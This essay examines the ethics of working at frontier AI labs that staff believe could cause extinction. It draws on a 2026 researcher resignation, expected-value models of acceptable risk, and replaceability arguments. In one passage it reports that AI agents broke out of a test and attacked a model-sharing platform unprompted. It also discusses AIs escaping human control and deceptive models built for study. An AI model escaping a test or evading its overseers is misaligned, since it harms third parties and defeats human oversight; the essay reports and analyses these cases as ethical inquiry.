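# The Ethics of Helping to Build an AI One Believes Is Dangerous

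## What does it mean to help build an AI one believes is dangerous?

The ethics of helping to build a dangerous AI concerns whether it is morally permissible for a person or organisation to contribute to an AI system that they believe could do grave harm. The harm is usually human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Weapons scientists faced a similar question in the twentieth century. AI is unusual in that many of the people building it say publicly that their own product might kill everyone, but also expect it to do a great deal of good if it doesn't.

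### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Both are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Coxon accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means an AI much smarter than any human. By the next day his post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

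Coxon gave his argument in the rest of the thread, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprinted. He expected superhuman systems soon, able to hack anything and to acquire real power. He wrote that the people building them earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they admit more fear in private than in press statements. By his account, many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon thought no private company should launch such a gamble. Rushing to solve alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend) should, he wrote, "require extraordinary confidence that no better trajectories exist". He was optimistic that better ones exist: agreements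 between US labs on the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

He had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts earnest. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He told the Wall Street Journal that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

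In November Coxon gave another reason, a chart of training efficiency from Anthropic's presentation to investors. He read it as evidence that algorithms are improving at an accelerating rate, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa…* (2026). It is hard for outsiders to judge this because the vertical axis has no numbers and a footnote describes the placement of the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic engineer considered it routine legal wording.

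Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon within a day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance of that within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

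In his reply, Hubinger gave little reason for keeping his job beyond his belief that Anthropic "is trying its best". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that stopping alone would give the lead to the least worried developers, which may well be his view but is the outlet's inference. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, gave as his own reason the hope that his safety research will lower the chance of extinction-level outcomes. Marks said the companies carry on because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise abuse the technology or build it less safely.

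Coxon and Hubinger share a belief but chose differently. Coxon gave no figure for his fear in the thread, and he may think the danger is greater than Hubinger does, but a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is already high enough to make most people hesitate. They more likely chose differently because of how each thinks his own work affects the danger, or what each thinks is permissible to take part in.

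Joe Benton acted on the same belief in a different way. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he agreed with Coxon that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. He had left two weeks before the article appeared and would join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Coxon himself said at Stanford University on 9 November that he was not sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back, as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported. Ten days later he told the news agency AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit and that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

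### Why some builders expect a catastrophe

The fear starts from the labs' attempt to automate AI research. If they succeed, AI systems could design their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress could become too fast for anyone to follow or check. Benton thinks that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents smarter than any human, whose drives diverge from their overseers' and whose capabilities nobody can effectively constrain. Developers cannot write good behaviour into these systems line by line. Marks says they can nudge a model towards behaving better but have no way to robustly align it. The plan, so far as there is one, Marks says, is for AIs to become good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Recent incidents have made the worry less abstract. In July 2026 OpenAI's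 agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Some builders also fear misuse, such as a person using AI to design a biological weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Others reject these fears. The newsletter Interconnects calls estimates of annihilation useless, and some researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they do not think the field is heading for the leap in capability that the argument assumes.

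People at other AI companies share such fears. The National reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned the day before Coxon's post that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. In July more than 1,100 staff of AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories' employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who reprinted the statement. Nearly all of these people presumably kept doing their jobs. The signatories called for a change in the conditions under which everyone builds AI, and someone can sincerely want that change while believing that nothing would improve if they alone stopped.

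### What counts as helping

Capability work, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, is the plainest way to help build one. Coxon's pretraining research belongs here. But a frontier lab needs a good deal besides researchers, and people who never touch a model can still speed its arrival:

- Safety work is meant to make systems less likely to cause harm. It may still help a company that is building dangerous ones, for instance if a better-behaved model is easier to sell.
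- Founders create an organisation that then employs everyone else. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, as ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recalled, and they thereby created both a lab that presents itself as more safety-minded and another competitor in the race.
- Funders range from early backers to the public. Anthropic sold shares worth 81 billion dollars when it joined the stock market in November 2026, so a great many investors now supply its capital.
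- Chip makers supply the processors on which labs train and run their models. Nvidia is the best-known. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, greeted a new OpenAI model that September with the words "AGI has arrived", AGI (artificial general intelligence) being AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.
- Directors oversee a company without building anything. Paul Christiano, once OpenAI's head of alignment, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned, although he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment.
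- Well-known people lend their reputation, by endorsing a company, working for it, or simply making the field look respectable.

Lending reputation is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Andy Matuschak (2023) describes how it works in his own case. Matuschak designs software and has never trained a large model. He wanted to build a new reading interface that would use one, and acquaintances told him that such a small project could not matter in a field already moving so fast. He agreed about the direct effect, but young designers look up to him and might turn their careers towards AI. Other people also copy his work, and the copies attract venture capital, which he regards as almost purely a force for acceleration. So he decided to keep AI projects private until he was confident of their benefit, to stop enthusing about AI papers on social media, and to be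 even warier of appearing as a guest at AI events. Whatever the size of these effects, they would be stronger for a famous scientist who joins a frontier lab.

Profiting from a lab is different from helping it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. He called those shares "blood money" at Stanford and, after some ridicule, promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations. Keeping shares that a company has already handed over does little to help it build anything. If keeping them was wrong, it was because he was benefiting from work he condemned, or because he had a financial interest in a company he was criticising.

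### Four cases

People can make any of these contributions with quite different aims and under quite different conditions, and four cases need separate treatment.

In the most common case, a person does capability work for some other reason, perhaps scientific discovery, cures for disease or a salary, while foreseeing that it may contribute to a catastrophe. The catastrophe is neither their goal nor a means to it, and they would be glad if it never happened. Coxon's years in pretraining are an example, at least for any part of them when he already held his present beliefs.

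Someone else may join a lab to reduce the risk, which is how Marks describes his own work. Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that funder, now works at Anthropic too, although he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he believes humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. People who join a lab to reduce the risk may not end up doing work that reduces it. Coxon chose Anthropic for its safety efforts and then did pretraining there, so his motive resembled Marks's but his daily work did not.

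A person might also create a harmful system on purpose, with harm as the goal or as a means to it. For example, a terrorist might want an AI that will kill, or a government might build one to destroy an enemy's cities. None of the researchers above wants this, but the case shows how much of the moral difference between a builder and an attacker depends on intention when both expect people might die. Some cases are borderline. A scientist who trains a deceptive model in a sealed laboratory to learn how to detect deception, for instance, creates a harmful system on purpose but intends no harm.

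Lastly, someone may help under threat. A criminal or a government may threaten to harm an engineer or her family unless she builds the system. In some thought experiments, the threat comes from a future AI that would punish those who had refused to help create it. Threats are different from competition. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race", and people at a company in a race may feel that they have no choice. He lost his unvested shares when he resigned, but nobody was going to hurt him for leaving.

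### Outcomes, duties and blame

Moral philosophers take two main approaches to these cases, and an example from medicine shows where they disagree. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor arrives whose organs would suit all five. If the surgeon secretly kills the visitor to use the organs, one person dies and five live.

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only according to how good its outcomes are, or can be expected to be, compared with the alternatives. A consequentialist therefore has to weigh the five lives the surgeon would save against the one he would take. She may well still condemn the killing, but only because of its consequences, such as people avoiding hospitals if someone found out. Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. A deontologist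 can say that the surgeon must not kill the visitor even if nobody would ever know and five patients would live. She can still care about outcomes. If the surgeon has one spare kidney and two patients who have agreed to receive it, she can tell him to give it to the one it will help most.

People in AI rarely say which kind of argument they are using, and they often use both. When Coxon asks whether better trajectories exist, he is comparing outcomes, and someone could answer him by showing that the alternatives are worse. When he objects to a private company launching the gamble, he seems to be concerned with who is entitled to take such a risk on everyone's behalf, and that objection could stand even if the odds were good. Matuschak declined to pick one ethical system and drew on utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism, which counts everyone's well-being equally), Christianity,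 Buddhism and Aristotle.

Whichever view one holds, whether an act is permissible, meaning not wrong to do, is a separate question from whether the person who does it deserves blame. Suppose the surgeon kills the visitor because a gang has taken his daughter and will shoot her otherwise. Many people would say that he acted wrongly but blame him far less than a surgeon who did it for money. Conversely, a surgeon who performs a necessary operation competently and with consent, while privately hoping the patient dies, has acted permissibly but still deserves blame.

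The distinction matters for AI because the builders' own beliefs are part of what people find disturbing. Suppose two researchers do identical pretraining work with the same effects, but one thinks talk of extinction is nonsense and the other puts the chance at 10%. If rightness depends only on actual effects, either both act permissibly or neither does, and their beliefs matter only for blame. If it depends on what a person has reason to expect, one may act permissibly and the other wrongly, but only if their evidence also differs, because ignoring good evidence of danger is no defence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic's remaining staff more shocking than the resignation that prompted them. His reaction makes sense if knowingly running a risk is worse than running it in ignorance.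 But it would be strange if Hubinger could improve his moral position by caring less about the evidence.

Coxon may have done something admirable by leaving, even if Hubinger does nothing wrong by staying, because an act can be good without being a duty.

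## Can good expected outcomes justify helping?

For a consequentialist, good expected outcomes can justify helping a frontier lab, but only if helping has at least as high an expected value as the person's best alternative. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The alternatives include taking a harmless job elsewhere and working against the project, for instance by campaigning for regulation or by evaluating the labs from outside, as Benton left Anthropic to do. So a researcher can't justify her job just by showing that it does more good than harm, because she might do more good by leaving.

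### A worked example

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab does both capability and safety work. Her capability work raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 10 million, her safety work lowers it by 3 in 10 million, and nobody would replace her if she left. With 8 billion people alive, her capability work adds 800 expected deaths (8 billion divided by 10 million) and her safety work averts 2,400, so she averts a net 1,600 expected deaths. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, so her work slightly lowers the chance that everyone dies rather than saving 1,600 particular people.

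Whether she should keep the job depends on what else she could do. The last two rows below are just as invented as the first:

| What she does | Change in the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her present job | −2 in 10 million | 1,600 |
| Leaves for unrelated work | none | 0 |
| Campaigns for a slowdown | −2.5 in 10 million | 2,000 |
| Moves to a job with only safety work | −3 in 10 million | 2,400 |

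Staying is better than leaving for unrelated work but worse than campaigning, which is in turn worse than finding a job without the capability work. Her safety work may also be less effective than she thinks, and staying is worse than doing nothing if the safety effect is below a threshold of 1 in 10 million. At half that threshold, for example, she averts 400 expected deaths and adds 800.

Nobody can measure either effect that finely. Informed people put the total risk anywhere from effectively zero to Hinton's 20% or higher, and moving an estimate from 10% to 11% is a change 100,000 times as large as the one she is trying to detect. She can't run an experiment, because history happens only once. She can only multiply guesses about how dangerous the whole enterprise is, how much of the danger comes from her lab, and how much of the lab's progress comes from her. If each guess could be wrong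 by a factor of three in either direction, her 1 in 10 million could be anything from 1 in 270 million to 1 in 370,000.

She doesn't need all of these numbers to judge which effect is larger. Both effects grow with the total danger, so she can ignore the total and ask whether her safety work does more to prevent a catastrophe than her capability work does to cause one. But her answer is still a guess, and a threefold advantage for safety is well within its margin of error. People who like their jobs also have a motive to overestimate that advantage.

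The example leaves out the AI's possible benefits. Once they are included in the calculation, the size of the total risk matters again, and so does whose benefits count.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept to get richer. He supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the last 150 years, and that each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. In this model, society should keep using the AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk.

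To compare the two, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person there consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while an extra year of comfortable life matters more. The best time to stop is when the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If growth is 10% and the annual risk is 1%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2%, it should stop at 5, and since the ratio is already 6, it should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

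With the 1% risk, how long society should run the AI depends heavily on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. Economists often describe this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction by that point.

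If death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6, then with γ at 2 even a life of infinite wealth scores only 7. Giving up a certain 6 for a chance of 7 makes sense only if the chance of dying is below one in seven, or about 14%. Jones's cut-off for this gamble is half that, because ordinary growth would bring people part of the way to a score of 7 anyway.

That figure comes from his second model, in which society faces the whole extinction risk once, at the moment it adopts the AI. Here he also lets AI halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones gets these cut-offs for the largest risk worth taking:

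| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. Extra wealth becomes less useful as people get richer, but a second century of life may be worth about as much as the first. If γ is 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists usually assume that γ is above 1.

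If γ is 2 or 3 and AI only makes people richer, a 10% risk, Hubinger's lowest estimate, is too high even if the wealth is infinite. If AI also doubles lifespans, 10% is comfortably acceptable. So two people at the same lab could agree about the danger and about ethics but disagree about whether society should go ahead, because only one of them expects AI to slow ageing.

Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety research that could lower the risk, and the option of waiting for it to do so. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each gives an individual the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they would want lower cut-offs.

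### The case for existing people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) centres the argument on longer lives. Bostrom introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence might destroy humanity, so the amount of risk he is now prepared to consider is striking. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically.

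In his simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. The cut-off is much lower if the medical gains are modest. It is one in three if survivors could expect 60 more years instead of 40.

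Including these benefits changes the hypothetical researcher's calculation. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 800 people die every seven minutes. If her capability work brought forward the end of ageing and disease by seven minutes, it would save about as many lives as its added risk would take in expectation. She has no better way to measure a seven-minute speedup than an added risk of 1 in 10 million, though the speedup sounds easy to achieve.

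But a choice between launching now and never launching is rather artificial, and Bostrom spends most of the paper on when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. He assumes that each person has a constant chance of about 1 in 40 of dying in any year. On that assumption, if the risk of catastrophe is now 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. For most starting risks, he calculates that the best delay is a few years at most. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

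The assumption of a constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is, at least for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is under 1% of those alive and about a third of the rate in the model, though the rate will rise as today's population ages. At the actual rate for the coming year, a one-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk by a little over half a percentage point.

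Bostrom also tests several changes to the model. The best launch date moves later if people care less about years in the distant future, or if extra years become less valuable to someone who already has hundreds. It usually moves earlier if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. It also moves earlier if society gives priority to the worst off, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

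In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Safety researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they would have the real system to study. A capability researcher might take this as a reason to carry on, since it is sometimes best to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would. But she can help only with the first half of the plan. Company leaders or governments would have to carry out the pause, and if competition prevents it, she will have helped bring about an earlier, more dangerous launch. Bostrom says that the models don't imply particular policies, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

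In February 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". His summary doesn't imply that he agrees with the paper, but many people in the field read his newsletter. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

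Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on counting only the interests of people who already exist, mainly the length and quality of their lives. He opened the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors. On the forum LessWrong, a reply to critics that is apparently his own describes this focus on existing people as perhaps one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different ethical views hold seats. The same reply acknowledges that ordinary people care about things the calculation omits, such as the world not ending. For example, a mother who would die for her children may not want to risk their lives for the chance to live another thousand years.

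### Future people and digital minds

Counting future generations usually makes the case for caution much stronger. If humanity could flourish for another billion years, a year's delay would lose roughly a billionth of that future, so it would be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. On Bostrom's assumptions about existing people, with a starting risk of 20%, the same delay had to lower the risk by about two percentage points, which is 20 million times as much. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they made survival more likely.

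But humanity faces other dangers while it waits, which weakens the case for very long delays. Binder models this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), comparing the one-time risk of launching AGI with the risks that accumulate without it. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should, because they will die fairly soon anyway. If so, a founder's sincere willingness to risk his own life on his product should do little to reassure the public.

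Jones found a case in which concern for future people makes the gamble more attractive. When he reduced the discount on the future, the largest acceptable risk in return for infinite wealth fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. But when AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised that limit from 30% to 91%. The birth rate in this model is constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster, and a society that cares about future people values the additional lives. Even in a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, a utilitarian would accept a 50% chance of extinction to double life expectancy.

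These results depend on AI being available now or never. If people could wait twenty years for a safer system, later generations would still get their longer lives, and humanity would lose only the benefits of those twenty years. So the 91% figure applies to a choice that society probably doesn't face.

The hardest question about what to count concerns AI systems themselves. If some digital minds are conscious and can be happy, a utilitarian should count their happiness equally with ours, and there could eventually be far more of them than us. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assesses the value of alignment work on three moral views. If only people alive now matter, or only the survival of the human species, the work is clearly valuable. If the goal is to fill the cosmos with happy beings of any kind, its value is much less certain and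 may be close to zero, because AIs that escape human control might build a large and happy civilisation themselves. A key question in the post is whether such AIs would be less likely to be conscious than aligned ones, and it gives considerations on both sides.

On this last view, the hypothetical researcher can't treat her safety work as a benefit just because it keeps humans alive. The 2,400 expected deaths it averts still count, but they are a tiny part of the total, and she may not know whether the rest is positive or negative. Bostrom's timing paper sets digital minds aside.

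### The charge against utilitarians in AI companies

The day after Coxon resigned, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which accuses utilitarians at AI companies of endangering humanity with this kind of reasoning. He argues that they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If they were mistaken about AI consciousness, they would have risked everyone's life for machines that felt nothing. But Hendrycks objects to taking that risk even if the machines would be happy.

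Hendrycks has a good case about what utilitarianism implies. If digital minds would be numerous and happy enough, it can favour accepting a substantial risk to humans, and a utilitarian can't reject that result merely because the beneficiaries aren't human. Whether people in the labs believe this is a separate question, which needs evidence about particular people. Hubinger and Marks, at least, wrote about extinction as a disaster to prevent, and some people at the labs who want superintelligence quickly may simply hope that it will cure their parents.

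Effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible, discussed the article in a thread on their forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One commenter pointed out that a utilitarian can favour human survival without giving humans special status, because AIs might be incapable of well-being, or might suffer. Another argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal and have no reason to create happiness for anyone, so even someone who cared only about happy AIs would have to solve alignment first. Somebody replied that an AI with the goal of maximising its own well-being might succeed while killing everyone. That could happen, but developers can't count on giving an AI that goal if they can't reliably choose its goals.

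Another reply is to accept that impartial reasoning could lead to this conclusion and ask why that should count against it. One commenter observed that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't settle the matter, because slave owners had to give up an unjust advantage, whereas Hendrycks is asking people not to risk everyone's lives.

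Hendrycks defends an alternative called eigenism. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that a person's concern for others should depend on how connected they are to her, so she rightly cares more about her children, friends and community than about strangers, but still cares about strangers to some degree. An eigenist could refuse to trade her family for a galaxy of unfamiliar machines, however happy the machines might be. Commenters on the forum worried that if people are more connected to others of their own nationality or race, the principle seems to imply that they should care less about everyone else. Hendrycks denies that eigenism supports racism. Someone can share his objection to gambling with humanity without accepting eigenism, since she might think that human survival has a value of its own.

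Maximising expected value has another notorious implication, which doesn't depend on digital minds. Suppose someone offers a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. The expected value is 1.02 times the world's current value, so a person who maximises expected value accepts, and accepts again whenever the offer is repeated. Over ten rounds the expected value grows by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is about 0.1%. *Fermi paradox and the St. Petersburg paradox* reprints a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen put this problem to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cowen asked what chance there would be of having anything left. Bankman-Fried answered that the bets might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

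The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection to such bets by noting that all of the gain in expected value comes from one "super-amazing sliver of probability-space". AI development resembles these bets in one respect, because labs that survive one risky model go on to build the next. A consequentialist can reject the bets and still judge actions by their outcomes. If well-being has a ceiling, as it does in Jones's models with γ at 2, nothing could double the value of a life that already scores 6 out of 7. But she would also need a similar ceiling on the value that more lives can add, which is harder to defend because it implies that the billionth happy person matters less than the first.

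### Waiting to find out

A consequentialist can also answer Hendrycks by arguing for delay. If a cosmos full of happy minds is possible at all, it will presumably still be possible in fifty years, but human extinction is permanent, and launching too early may leave neither humans nor happy machines. Someone who values digital minds enormously therefore has a strong reason to keep humans alive and in control until they know which machines are conscious and how to make them happy.

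Bostrom's argument is a reminder that waiting is also irreversible for the people who die during the delay. But their deaths don't prevent anyone else from having a future, so a consequentialist who counts future people will think extinction is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over a longer period.

The value of a delay also depends on whether anyone would act on what they learned. Suppose the risk from a new system is either 2% or 30%, with equal probability, and two years of testing would show which. The average risk is 16%. Someone who accepts Jones's cut-off of 7% for infinite wealth should wait for the test and launch only if the result is good. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 97% cut-off would launch whatever the result, so the result alone has no value to her. Tests do help in Bostrom's fuller model, because safety work continues while people wait, and a bad result is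 a reason to give that work more time.

Even modelling can go wrong on this point. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, his code had settled on answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected code showed that a pause was worthwhile under some assumptions. A researcher estimating the effects of her own career in her head should expect to make bigger mistakes than a specialist working with a few equations.

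This only partly helps the consequentialist. Delay is attractive because it sacrifices little compared with what it protects. If the choice were between gambling now and losing the chance forever, a utilitarian who expected enough happy AIs might still have to gamble. Her case for human survival would then depend on how the facts turned out, and Hendrycks could reasonably object that it shouldn't.

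### Following rules instead of calculating

Some consequentialists think that people shouldn't decide these questions case by case. Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. A rule consequentialist tells a doctor not to lie to patients, even when a lie might help, because patients do better when they can trust doctors. She evaluates the rule by its outcomes, then judges the act by the rule. An ordinary consequentialist can also use rules, but only as a practical guide, on the grounds that she will make fewer mistakes that way.

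The decision whether to help build dangerous AI seems well suited to rules. The quantities are too small to measure, the people estimating them often have salaries and stock at stake, and a mistake could be permanent. Small contributions to the risk also add up. If 10,000 people each raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, together they raise it by 1 in 1,000, which comes to 8 million expected deaths. Each person might think her own contribution too small to worry about, but a rule applies to all of them.

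When labs decide separately, the most optimistic one also tends to determine the outcome. Suppose ten labs could each launch the same system, whose true risk is too high. Each lab estimates the risk independently and has a one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that it is acceptable. The chance that at least one lab goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If no lab could launch until a majority judged the risk acceptable, the chance of a mistaken launch would be under 1%. Real labs share evidence and incentives, so their errors would not be independent and this rule would help less, but it would still prevent a single optimistic lab from launching on its own judgement.

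The right rule for an individual is harder to state. "Never work for a frontier lab" is simple, but it would rule out safety work that might be very valuable. "Never work for one unless you expect to do more good than harm" hardly helps, because people would still have to make the calculation they were trying to avoid. A more useful rule might forbid capability work that a person believes raises the risk of extinction, unless people with no stake in the company have checked her reasons for thinking the benefits are greater. This would allow exceptions without leaving the decision entirely to her.

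A rule can also work well if everyone follows it but do harm if only a few do. If everyone refused to do capability work, the danger would largely disappear. If only the researchers who feared extinction refused, the labs might carry on with the people least worried about safety, and the outcome would depend on how easily the labs could replace those who refused.

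## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

If someone else really would build it anyway, that matters a great deal to a consequentialist. Consequentialists care about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If an equally able researcher would do the same work on the same day, taking the job changes almost nothing, for good or ill. But replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person refused, is rarely complete, so a person who appeals to it needs some idea of how incomplete it is.

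Many builders who fear AI rely on some version of the argument that someone else would build it anyway. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he doesn't think better medicine or faster growth can justify developing superintelligence at the present level of risk. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it instead. He adds that people can abuse this argument, for example when they mainly want to be part of the action.

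### A scientist who says it makes no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses the same excuse. One of its cases is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that his country would be better off without the research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. The same excuse would cover almost any crime, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, and few people would accept it from a torturer. Yet Glover thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

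A weaker excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that a person who adds an unnoticeable amount to a harm is responsible for that fraction of it.

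He applies this only to harms that come in degrees. An election is different because a vote either changes the result or does nothing. Extinction is more like an election. A researcher's work will probably not affect whether everyone dies, but it has a tiny chance of determining the outcome, and expected value includes that chance.

The weapons scientist isn't making the bandits' mistake, though, because he claims that his effect is zero rather than small. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks it doesn't help to ask him what would happen if everyone did the same. Fully described, the scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone did that, the total amount of weapons research wouldn't change. If the description leaves out other people's behaviour, the test can lead to terrible decisions, such as a country disarming alone even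 if its enemies would then destroy it.

Glover looks instead at the side effects of taking or refusing the job. If the scientist refuses, he could find more useful research to do, which his replacement might never have looked for. By refusing on principle, he also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to slow it down by working badly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. One refusal can also lead to others, as withdrawals do when people lose confidence in a currency. But Glover accepts that side effects don't always make refusing the better choice. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

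These side effects vary a lot among people who build AI. Coxon's resignation started a public argument, but most engineers could leave a lab without anybody outside their team noticing.

Fairness might give the obscure engineer a reason to refuse anyway. If other people have given up large salaries to slow AI down, she may be taking advantage of their restraint. Glover thinks a complaint of unfairness has force only when someone's absence makes others work harder, as when one person stops pushing a car uphill. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, replies that a person who worries about fairness thinks unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone.

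### George and his integrity

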